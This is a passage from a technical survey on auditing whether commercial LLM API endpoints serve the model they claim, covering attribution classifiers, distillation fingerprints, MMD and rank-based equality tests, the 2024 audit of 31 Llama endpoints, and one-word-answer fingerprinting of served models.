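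In two tests, the classifier had to name the source of a text from three candidates: people, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and either Claude or Google's Flan-T5. The average F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.94. Neither test included text from any other model, so these scores do not measure how the classifier would label such text.

Even with book-length texts, attribution methods can perform much worse when the source model is missing from their training data. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max, write books averaging 49,000 words. They removed one model at a time from the training data and tested existing attribution methods on its books. Performance fell by up to 70%, even with 10 to 35 training books for each of the other models.

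A rule for answering "none of these" can work on some unlisted models and fail on others. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues limited the candidates to GPT, Claude and Gemini, and rejected a text if none of the three adapted copies predicted it better than the original, unadapted model. The rule rejected 68.2% of texts by Falcon3 7B and 74.6% of those by Granite 3.0 8B, two small open models. But it rejected at most 0.4% of texts by each of seven recent models from DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi. A host could well substitute one of these seven to save money, and the rule would almost always attribute its text to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

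### Models trained on other models' text

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output, can pass on the stronger model's style along with its abilities. Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would score 50%). They also trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier distinguished the two copies 98.9% of the time, although both had started from the same weights.

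Ko and colleagues tested whether a student model's text reveals its teacher, using six public models whose makers said they had trained them on text from GPT, Claude or Gemini. ATLAS attributed 63.3% to 93.6% of a student's texts to the right teacher, depending on the student. Some of this evidence is grammatical. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that recurring sequences of parts of speech identified a student's teacher better than counts of single words. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also found teachers' part-of-speech patterns in their students' answers.

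ATLAS also attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts and 92.2% of Grok 4.7's to GPT, and 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's to Claude. The method could only choose among three families, so these results do not establish that the models' developers used distillation. However, a close match to GPT or Claude is weaker evidence of the source model because other models' texts can also match them.

A classifier can still tell a student from its teacher, though. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on text from both models to distinguish the two. The classifiers were right 74.6% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B, and 99.6% of the time for Mistral NeMo 12B and its student. A student sold under its teacher's name might therefore pass a check against other model families but fail a direct comparison with the teacher.

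Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that models trained on exactly the same data could still be told apart when they differed in size, in training settings or only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

### Detecting a change without naming the source

A buyer can check whether an endpoint has changed by comparing old and new answers to the same prompts, without a list of candidate models. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tried this on five older OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct). They asked each model for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets on fixed topics, collecting 22,000 texts per model. For each text they measured features such as length, the share of long words, sentiment, vocabulary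 variety, and perplexity, which is high when another model (here GPT-2) predicts the text poorly.

They compared batches with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of texts in two batches with a feature value of at most $x$, the test uses the largest gap between them:

$$D=\max_x|F_1(x)-F_2(x)|.$$

A gap larger than about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ between two batches of $n$ texts each counts as a change at the 5% level. The perplexity test detected a change in all four comparisons between different models and in none of the five comparisons of a model with itself. Five comparisons are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

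If an API diverts only some requests to another model, the perplexity gap shrinks in proportion. The gap between text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was 0.365, so diverting a tenth of requests from one to the other would produce a gap of about 0.037. That would exceed the threshold once each batch had about 2,800 texts. Diverting 1% would require about 280,000 texts per batch, because detecting a gap one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many texts.

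Dima and colleagues did better with plain word counts. With 11,000 texts per batch, they detected a 3% difference in the mixture of these two models 97% of the time. Real audits would probably be less sensitive, because the mixed batches in this experiment overlapped, which removed much of the chance variation that separate batches would have.

The test also detects changes unrelated to the weights. Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3 70B's system prompt telling the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The reviews looked normal, but their average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the test detected the difference easily. A similar line about the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered sentiment, to 0.48.

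An auditor needs a fixed reference sample to detect gradual changes, because comparing each week's output only with the previous week's could miss a large change made in small steps. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and applied the resulting weight change in steps, from 5% to 100% of its full strength. Most neighboring steps were nearly indistinguishable, but the model became steadily easier to tell from the original.

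### Compared with tests on human authors

The table applies three of the standards for human authorship to these designs.

| Study | Did all models answer the same prompts? | Were test topics or genres new? | Could the true source be off the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the tests on other prompt collections | Only in a side test, with no "none of these" option |
| McGovern and colleagues | Yes, in the main collections | Yes, in some tests | Yes, but the answer was only "human" or "machine" |
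| Modarres and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the tests on held-out collections | No |
| Ko and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with a new system prompt | Only in the experiment with three families |
| Shetty and colleagues | Same writing procedure, different books | Yes, in some tests | Yes |
| Dima and colleagues | Yes | No | There was no list, and any change counted |

These studies control prompts more strictly than most work on human authors does, including the topic confusion task, which matched only broad subjects. Researchers can also generate as much text as they like from a model, and can give it the same prompt twice to see how much its answers vary. Sun and colleagues measured word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.66 between two answers by the same chat model and 0.50 between answers by different models.

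Open lists remain the weak point, as they are for human authors, and models can also change style on request. Sun and colleagues could still identify their four open models 91.4% of the time when every prompt asked for plain text without formatting, but all four models received that instruction in both the training and test data. A relay's hidden system prompt would affect only the suspect endpoint, not the reference samples. Ko and colleagues came closer to that case by changing the system prompt only in the test, which lowered ATLAS's score by less than two percentage points. However, their new prompt asked the models to write as a patent specialist or a forum member rather than to imitate another model.

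## The audit of 31 Llama endpoints with matched prompts

A buyer can check whether an endpoint serves the claimed model without a list of candidate models. The buyer collects trusted answers from the claimed model and tests whether the endpoint's answers come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* and ran it on 31 commercial endpoints that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them failed.

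### The two hypotheses

The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects answers to them from a trusted reference and from the endpoint. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the reference gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the endpoint does. The test chooses between

$$H_0:\ P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\ \text{ for every prompt in the set and every answer,}$$

$$H_1:\ P(y\mid x)\neq Q(y\mid x)\ \text{ for at least one of them.}$$

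The reference can be a copy of the published weights that the auditor runs. It can also be the same endpoint at an earlier date, in which case the test checks for changes over time. The endpoint and the reference must use the same sampling settings and maximum length.

This is verification with an open candidate set, because $H_1$ covers every other model and every alteration of the claimed one. Rejecting $H_0$ therefore shows that the answers differ but does not identify the cause.

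The main difficulty is the number of possible answers. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{255}$ possible 50-token answers. An auditor may never see the same answer twice, and so cannot simply compare how often each one occurs.

### The distance between two sets of answers

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gets around this by scoring how similar pairs of answers are. If both sides have the same distribution, an answer from the endpoint should on average resemble the reference's answers as much as they resemble one another. With $p$ and $p'$ standing for two independent answers from the reference, $q$ and $q'$ for two from the endpoint, and $k$ for the similarity score, which statisticians call a kernel,

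$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=E[k(p,p')]+E[k(q,q')]-2E[k(p,q)].$$

Gao and colleagues got the best results from the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Dividing by the maximum length $L$ makes an answer score 1 against itself:

$$k(y,y')=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

Suppose a prompt is a request for a four-word sentence about a town's museum. The reference returns "The museum opened early" and "The museum opened late". The endpoint returns "The gallery opened early" and "A gallery opened early".

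| Pair | Matching positions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| The two reference answers | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| The two endpoint answers | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| "The museum opened early" and "The gallery opened early" | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| "The museum opened early" and "A gallery opened early" | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| "The museum opened late" and "The gallery opened early" | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| "The museum opened late" and "A gallery opened early" | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

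The four pairs with one answer from each side average 0.5, so the estimated distance is 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. With more answers, the auditor averages over all pairs within each side and all pairs across the two sides.

The Hamming kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it misses some differences. If one model answers "red wine" half the time and "white beer" the other half, and another model answers "red beer" and "white wine" equally often, the distance between them is zero. A kernel that counted only identical answers would detect this difference with enough samples, but it would find almost no matches in a small sample of long answers. In one of Gao and colleagues' comparisons, the identical-answer kernel detected an 8-bit copy of a model 4% of the time, and the Hamming kernel detected it 79% of the time.

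### From a distance to a p-value

Two samples from the same model will rarely have a distance of exactly zero, so the auditor has to know how large a distance chance alone would produce. Gao and colleagues simulated this by drawing both samples from the reference, computing the distance, and repeating this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated distances at least as large as the one observed.

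The alternative is a permutation test, which needs no extra answers. The auditor shuffles the labels "reference" and "endpoint" among the answers and computes the distance again. The four museum sentences can form two pairs in three ways. The true grouping gives 0.5, and the other two both give −0.25. (An estimate can fall below zero because it leaves out each answer's perfect match with itself.) The observed distance is the largest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3, the smallest possible with four answers. Hundreds of answers allow many more groupings, so a real difference can produce a very small p-value.

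### Why the prompts have to match

The full test uses many prompts and sets the kernel to zero for any two answers to different prompts. The overall distance is therefore the average of the per-prompt distances. Both sets of answers come from the same prompts in the same proportions, so a difference in subject matter cannot cause a rejection. A comparison of last month's logs with this month's could produce a rejection just because customers asked about different things.

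The audit had to match the template as well as the visible prompt. Software wraps each prompt in a template before the model sees it, and the default template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date. The providers' token counts showed that they were not using this template in the summer of 2024, so Gao and colleagues used the older Llama 3 template for their reference. With the default template, endpoints serving the correct model might have failed the test because their prompts lacked the date.

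The result applies only to the prompts in the set. For an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, the test had a power of 100% with prompts from French or Spanish Wikipedia, 27% with German and 11% with English. An auditor who tested only in English would probably have passed a copy that a French-speaking customer could detect easily. The prompts were also single messages, and the test can fail on long conversations.

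A dishonest provider could also exploit the fixed prompt set. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognizes known test prompts, sends them to the genuine model, and answers all other prompts with a cheaper one. Asking the same question ten times in a row makes an audit easier to recognize.

### Simulated alterations and swaps

In the main simulations, the models had to continue 25 prompts, each a 100-character fragment from Wikipedia in one of five languages. Each side gave an average of 10 answers per prompt, of at most 50 tokens each, for a total of at most 12,500 tokens. That is close to the length of Eder's samples from novels, but spread over 250 separate answers. At a significance level of 5%, the test wrongly reported a difference 4% to 7% of the time when the reference was compared with itself.

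Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with lower-precision versions and with watermarked versions, whose word choices carried a hidden statistical signal that identifies the provider's output. The median power was 77.4%, but results varied widely, as the table shows for two kinds of quantized copy. Providers return text instead of tokens, so the researchers also ran the test on characters, which is harder.

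| Claimed model | 4-bit copy, by tokens | 4-bit copy, by characters | 8-bit copy, by tokens | 8-bit copy, by characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 38% | 79% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 44% | 30% | 15% |

The 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B was practically indistinguishable from the original. In some cases, collecting more answers makes a copy easier to detect. When the test compared characters, its power to detect the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B rose from 30% with 10 answers per prompt to 96% with 50.

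Models from other families were much easier to detect. The test, run on characters, caught every swap between a Llama or Mistral model and one of the other models tried, including Gemma, Phi-3, OLMo and five OpenAI models. It was less reliable between Llama versions, where its power was about 75% in two typical comparisons and ranged from 53% to 100%. The lowest power was for an endpoint that claimed to serve Llama-3.1 70B but served the 8B model, a swap that would save a provider money. The test detected an 8-bit copy of the 70B model with 99% power, although most buyers would object more to the 8B model.

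The test also detects changes that don't alter the weights. When one side sampled at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 and the other at 1, it detected the difference at least 97% of the time.

### The results from summer 2024

The 31 endpoints belonged to nine providers and served Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 in 8B and 70B sizes. Gao and colleagues collected answers in July and August 2024. They tested the 70B models on the Wikipedia task only, and the 8B models also on programming problems and general instructions, with answers of up to 250 tokens. They used a significance level of 1%, corrected for testing several tasks. They repeated each test on fresh samples and failed an endpoint if at least half the repeats rejected it. At the most expensive endpoint, the Wikipedia test cost $0.14 and the test on general instructions cost $0.93.

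All four Amazon Bedrock endpoints failed, as did all four of Perplexity's, two of Groq's four and one of Fireworks's four. The endpoints of Azure, Deepinfra, Together, Replicate and Anyscale passed. One of the eleven failures, Amazon's Llama-3 70B endpoint, was borderline, because the paper gives two rejection rates for it, 32% and 58%, on either side of the cut-off. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, had co-founded Together, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

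Results also depended on the task. Fireworks's Llama-3.1 8B endpoint passed on Wikipedia (4% rejection rate) but failed on programming problems (100%) and general instructions (90%). Answers to the last two were longer, which may explain part of the difference.

Some endpoints were at least as far from the reference as a different model would have been. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the full-precision weights. Llama-3 8B was also 0.03 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.04 from Microsoft's Phi-3 mini. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference's. In one set of three samples, all three continued a book reference with the same publisher and the same year, 1988. A lower temperature reduces variation, as do other changes in how a host runs a model, and the audit did not establish the cause. A rejection therefore does not show that the endpoint has switched to another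 model family, even when the distance is large.

A rejection is also a poor guide to quality. Fireworks's flagged endpoint solved 68% of the programming problems, compared with 67% for the full-precision reference. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B solved 6%. Larger distances tended to go with larger gaps in accuracy, but distance explained only about 39% of the variation in those gaps.

Passing the test is also weak evidence, at least for the small models. Under the audit's rules, the test would have detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B at most 7% of the time on any of the three tasks. Together's endpoints passed every test, even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization.

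The audit describes services as they were in 2024. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints while the researchers were still collecting data, and Together had changed its prompt template by October.

### Honest deployments that differ

Cai and colleagues repeated the test with 8-bit copies and found it less effective. For the smaller model they tried, power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which the test would reject an honest endpoint. For the 70B Llama models, the test worked when every answer came from the 8-bit copy, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers did. Part of the gap between these results and the median power of 77.4% arises because the median also covers watermarks and 4-bit copies, which are often easier to detect. Gao and colleagues had also found a power of only 8% for one 8B model.

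Cai and colleagues also objected that honest deployments of the same model can differ widely, so a difference in software may look like fraud. They cited Together as an example, but its endpoints had passed the 2024 audit, so this does not show that the test flags honest providers. Their own experiment supports the objection better. They sent 100 prompts to several API services and to local copies of Llama-3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with every system set to pick the most likely token each time. Identical arithmetic would have produced identical answers, but the services' answers never matched the local ones exactly.

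*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. The paper cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on the same software, produced 80 different answers even though the model always picked the most likely token.

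For one Qwen model, switching software libraries changed the output about as much as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that users have to decide whether to accept such a difference as noise.

Gao and colleagues had built one such decision into their audit. They accepted the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, which makes the null hypothesis composite, meaning that more than one distribution counts as honest. They tested each endpoint against both and rejected it only if both p-values were below the threshold $\alpha$:

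$$p_{32}<\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad p_{16}<\alpha.$$

If an endpoint honestly serves the 16-bit version, $p_{16}$ falls below $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so the probability that both p-values fall below $\alpha$ is also at most $\alpha$. The auditor can add any number of honest configurations in this way without raising the false-positive rate, but the test loses power because it misses a substitute that resembles any one of them.

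This drawback can be severe. The test is one of the two older ones that detected no diverted requests in *API-TAIL*, whose own method accepts 16 to 19 configurations. TokenRhythm Technologies also ran the test closer to its original design, with 10 answers per prompt, 200 requests and 11 accepted configurations. The test still detected nothing, even when a quarter of the answers came from a DeepSeek model instead of the claimed Qwen model.

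### Ranking one answer among a hundred

An auditor with a copy of the weights can get more information from each request. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint once and to a local copy of the claimed model 100 times. They then use the local copy to score all 101 answers by how unlikely their tokens are. Each token is ranked among the local model's predictions for that position, where 1 is the most likely, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks.

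The test then ranks the endpoint's score among the local ones. If $a$ of the $m$ local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer and $b$ score the same, the rank is

$$r=\frac{a+Ub}{m},$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores higher than 93 of 100 local answers and ties with 2 gets a rank between 0.93 and 0.95. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, every rank is about equally likely, so the ranks from 100 prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute whose wording surprises the local model will produce too many high ranks. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

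The rank test doesn't need to repeat any prompt and can use ordinary user requests, so a provider would find it harder to recognize the audit. Zhu and colleagues compared it with the MMD test, using 100 requests for each, a temperature of 0.5 and answers of up to 30 tokens. They scored each test by its average power as the share of substituted requests went from none to all. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the rank test scored 0.39 to 0.64 and the MMD test 0.21 to 0.63. The comparison put the MMD test at some disadvantage because it used 10 prompts instead of 25, and Gao and colleagues had found that the test's power grows with the number of prompts. Both tests were poor at detecting 8-bit copies, with no score above 0.16.

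On commercial endpoints, the two tests mostly agreed. Both rejected Llama-3.2 3B at the hosts Nebius and Novita in more than 94% of trials, and neither often rejected the same weights on a different Nvidia chip. They disagreed about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, which the MMD test rejected every time and the rank test rejected 19% of the time. They disagreed because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. This moved every later character by one position, and the MMD test's Hamming kernel compares answers position by position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

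The rank test needs a local copy of the model, so it cannot check an endpoint advertised as Claude or GPT. The MMD test can check one if the auditor has another source of answers they trust, such as the developer's own API. A provider that knows how the audit works could evade either test. Cai and colleagues would prefer providers to run models on hardware that can attest which weights it has loaded.

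### When only some requests are diverted

The drop in power when a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy follows from the definition of the distance. If a provider diverts a share $\epsilon$ of requests to a substitute with distribution $R$, the endpoint's distribution is $Q_\epsilon=(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon R$. Let $A$ be the average similarity of two answers from the claimed model, $B$ that of two answers from the substitute, and $C$ that of one answer from each. Two answers from the endpoint both come from the claimed model with probability $(1-\epsilon)^2$, both from the substitute with probability $\epsilon^2$, and otherwise one from each. The distance is therefore

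$$A+\left[(1-\epsilon)^2A+2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)C+\epsilon^2B\right]-2\left[(1-\epsilon)A+\epsilon C\right]=\epsilon^2(A+B-2C).$$

The expression in the last brackets is the distance between the claimed model and the substitute. Diverting a tenth of the requests thus shrinks the distance to a hundredth. The distances that arise by chance between two honest samples of $N$ answers shrink in proportion to $1/N$, so the auditor needs about

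$$N\propto\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}$$

answers from each side. The word-count formula for the *Federalist* has the same form, and Zhu and colleagues proved a similar rule for the rank test.

The table assumes that 250 answers are just enough to detect a full substitution. The costs use the highest price in the 2024 audit, $0.14 for 250 short answers, and leave out the cost of the reference.

| Share of requests diverted | Answers needed from the endpoint | Cost |
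|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | $0.14 |
| 50% | 1,000 | $0.56 |
| 20% | 6,250 | $3.50 |
| 10% | 25,000 | $14 |
| 1% | 2,500,000 | $1,400 |

Collecting 25,000 answers to 25 prompts means sending each prompt 1,000 times, which a provider would almost certainly notice. That is a bigger obstacle than the cost, at least when the answers are short.

An auditor can do much better if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the claimed model almost never gives. Zhang and colleagues, who built the IRIS test on random digits, call such an answer a tell. If the substitute produces a tell with probability $q$, the chance of seeing none in $m$ requests is $(1-\epsilon q)^m$, so an auditor who accepts a probability $\delta$ of missing the substitution needs about

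$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}$$

requests. This grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. With $q=0.5$ and a 5% chance of a miss, 60 requests are enough when the provider diverts a tenth of its traffic, and 600 when it diverts a hundredth.

The savings depend on how rare the tell is on an honest endpoint. To keep the false-positive rate at 5% over 600 requests, the claimed model must produce the tell less than once in 12,000 answers, and the auditor would need about 36,000 reference answers with no tells to be 95% confident of that. *API-TAIL* allows for a few odd answers from honest hosts. It counts the answers that remain very unlikely under the claimed model and flags an endpoint only if it returns more of them than any accepted configuration normally would. For one pair of Qwen models with a tenth of requests diverted, doubling the audit from 200 to 400 requests raised the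 test's power from 33% to 62%.

Zhang and colleagues found that many substitutions between commercial models leave telltale signs. In a typical pair, the number of requests needed to distinguish honest from diluted service fell from about 64 to 32, 16 and 8 as the diverted share rose from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40%. These figures cover the 218 of 272 pairs in which the two models' answers differed clearly enough. The other 54 included pairs of close relatives within the Qwen3 and GPT-4 lines. The $1/\epsilon^2$ rule is therefore likely to apply when a provider diverts a few requests to a close relative of the claimed model.

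## One-word answers as fingerprints for 165 served models

An auditor who can choose the questions can fingerprint a model from very short answers. In July 2026 Tomáš Bruckner published a census of 165 models served through OpenRouter, based entirely on one-word answers to trivial prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are poor sources of random numbers, and each has its own bias. In 30 answers to the English version of that prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly gave 53. GPT-4o divided its answers among 42, 37 and 57, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

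The census used ten tasks of this kind, such as naming a random color or city, in each of four languages, for a total of 40 combinations that Bruckner calls cells. Bruckner sent each prompt many times and collected 326,047 responses in all. A model's fingerprint is its set of 40 answer distributions, one per cell. The census excluded endpoints that always reason before answering, because reasoning can change the answer.

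### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence in each cell and averaged over the cells. The divergence depends on entropy, a measure of how varied a set of answers is. If $P(a)$ is the share of answers that are $a$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(P)=-\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a).$$

A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that gives two answers equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. In the census the median cell had an entropy of 1.0 bit, so a typical question got answers about as varied as coin flips. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M=(P+Q)/2$, the divergence is

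$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=H(M)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}.$$

This measures how much variety increases when the auditor pools the two sets of answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no answers. In the invented example below, a reference and three endpoints each give 20 random numbers.

| Source | 47 | 42 | 53 | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
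| Endpoint A | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Endpoint B | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Endpoint C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

For endpoint B, the pooled answers split evenly between 47 and 42, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The reference and the endpoint each have an entropy of 0.72 bits on their own, so the divergence is 0.28.

Two batches from the same model also differ a little by chance. With $n$ answers in each batch and $K$ possible answers, the expected divergence is roughly $(K-1)/(4n\ln 2)$, or 0.07 for 15 answers spread over four options. In the census, the median divergence in a cell was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

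### Error rates and query cost

Bruckner tested verification by treating half of each model's answers as the reference and the other half as answers from the suspect endpoint. This gave 165 honest comparisons, and pairing each model with the other 164 gave 27,060 false claims. The table shows the equal error rate for random selections of cells, with 15 answers per cell.

| Cells | Requests to the endpoint | Equal error rate |
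|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 16 cells uses about 16,000 input tokens and 240 output tokens. It costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents, depending on the model.

Eder often needed thousands of words to attribute a novel. A few hundred are enough here because the auditor chose questions that models answer differently, and every word is an answer to one of them. In prose, most words provide little evidence of who wrote them. Even "upon", the best single marker in the *Federalist*, provides an average of only 7.7 bits of evidence per 1,000 words when Hamilton is the author and Madison the alternative. (The evidence is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio.) In the example above, one answer from the reference provides an average of 1.2 bits against endpoint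 B's distribution, as much as "upon" provides in about 160 words.

Each request starts a new conversation, so the answers are also separate draws, unlike neighboring words in a novel. Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded from their IRIS test that evidence accumulates across independent requests and not within one long reply.

The error rate would probably be higher than 7.3% for real substitutions, because most of the 27,060 false claims paired unrelated models, whereas a dishonest host would probably substitute a close relative. Adding cells may not help much if two relatives give nearly the same answers to every question.

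### Families and lineage

Bruckner also tested whether a fingerprint reveals a model's family, by assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbor. The assignment was correct for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% for guessing in proportion to family size. Every model that the method assigned to the GLM family belonged there, but only 43% of those it assigned to Gemini did. The overall figure somewhat understates the method's accuracy, because 17 models from unrelated developers shared the label "other" and did not form a real family.

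A model's answers sometimes clearly resemble those of its known ancestor. Cogito v2.1 671B, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5, a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, apparently because heavy further training had replaced the answers it inherited. A model whose answers don't match Llama's may therefore still be derived from Llama.

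A close match is hard to interpret too. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the distance between Palmyra's fingerprint and that of Qwen3 235B Instruct (2507), an open model from Alibaba, was 0.141, almost the same as the median distance between two halves of one model's answers (0.140). In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked a different set of questions with one-word answers and found that these two models were each other's nearest neighbors among 94.

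Writer's disclosures do not mention Qwen. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company states that it trained Palmyra X5 on 4 trillion tokens and bases its estimate of the computation on 50 billion active parameters (the weights used for each token). The Qwen model has 22 billion, according to its full name. The dates do not fit a simple copy either. Writer launched Palmyra X5 in April 2025, according to Amazon's *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window*, while the "2507" in the Qwen model's name refers to July 2025.

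The launch model therefore cannot derive from that exact Qwen release, but the two could share an ancestor, or Writer could have changed the served model later. Training on Qwen's output could also make the answers alike, as Sun and colleagues showed with student models. Parikh notes that the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) names an outside model, GLM-5.2, as the base for X5's successor. That makes a borrowed base for X5 more plausible but does not establish it, and the fingerprints show only that the two endpoints answer alike.

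### The same model at another host

The honest comparisons behind the 7.3% error rate used two halves of one collection, so both had the same mix of hosts and settings. This is like testing an authorship method on two parts of the same book. In a real audit, the reference usually comes from the developer and the suspect answers come from someone else's servers.

Bruckner compared hosts for the 31 models with two or more hosts, which gave 34 pairs. The median distance between two hosts of the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. The AUC, the probability that a pair from the same model is closer than a pair from different models, fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

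The effect on an audit is larger than that drop suggests. Ten of the 34 same-model pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. If the reference came from another host, a threshold that let only 5% of substitutes pass would therefore reject about 29% of the endpoints advertised as serving the right model. Some of those ten may be real substitutions, so the true false-positive rate could be lower. The largest distance was 0.716, between Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare and on Parasail. Even GPT-4 differed by 0.392 between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI's own service.

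A reference fingerprint and a suspect's answers may also differ because they were collected at different times. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) used criteria fixed in advance to test whether the same request to the same model name gives the same result on another day. They concluded that on a shared endpoint "a model name is not a frozen instrument". Running the model on their own server with more consistent software helped only under light load, and heavy load raised disagreement 8.4-fold. The most common one-word answers may be more stable than the longer judgments in that study. When Parikh asked 14 models the same questions again, weeks to three months later, their most common answers matched on 89% of questions.

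### Scoring answers by likelihood

Divergence wastes information when there are only one or two answers per question, because so few answers cannot describe a distribution. Parikh instead counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer to 96 English questions, such as "Name a smell", and picked the model most likely to have produced the new answers. If a model gave answer $a$ to question $c$ in $n(c,a)$ of $N(c)$ earlier samples, that answer adds

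$$\log\frac{n(c,a)+0.1}{N(c)+0.1V(c)}$$

to the model's score, where $V(c)$ is the number of different answers across all models plus one. The 0.1 keeps a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out completely.

Suppose that model A answered "petrichor" five times out of six, that model B never did, and that $V$ is 20. The estimated probabilities are 5.1/8 and 0.1/8, so one more "petrichor" favors A over B by 51 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace added the logarithms of such ratios in the same way, but with far less informative words.

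Forty answers, one to each of 40 questions, were enough to identify the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. On a subset of 66 questions, the likelihood method scored 92% with forty answers, while Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 65% on the same data. Parikh also collected answers from ten models at a second host, DeepInfra, under code names, and the method identified all ten. Because there were only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from 69% to 100%.

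This is attribution from a closed set, whereas Bruckner's 7.3% is for verification, so the two figures can't be used to rank the methods. Attribution tolerates differences between hosts better, because two hosts of the same model can differ and still both be closest to that model. In an audit of 96 endpoints of 13 open models, Parikh found that 92 were closest to the model their hosts claimed to serve. Comparing each endpoint's answers directly with those from other hosts of the same model flagged 22 endpoints, 18 of which were still closest to the claimed model.

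### A test with a p-value

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a formal significance test from short answers, which they call distributional fingerprint auditing. The auditor asks five multiple-choice questions, two in Chinese and three in English, 50 times each, or 250 requests in all. The options are letters, numbers, colors and the like, and replies that match no option form a separate category. A stored reference holds 1,000 answers per question from a trusted endpoint.

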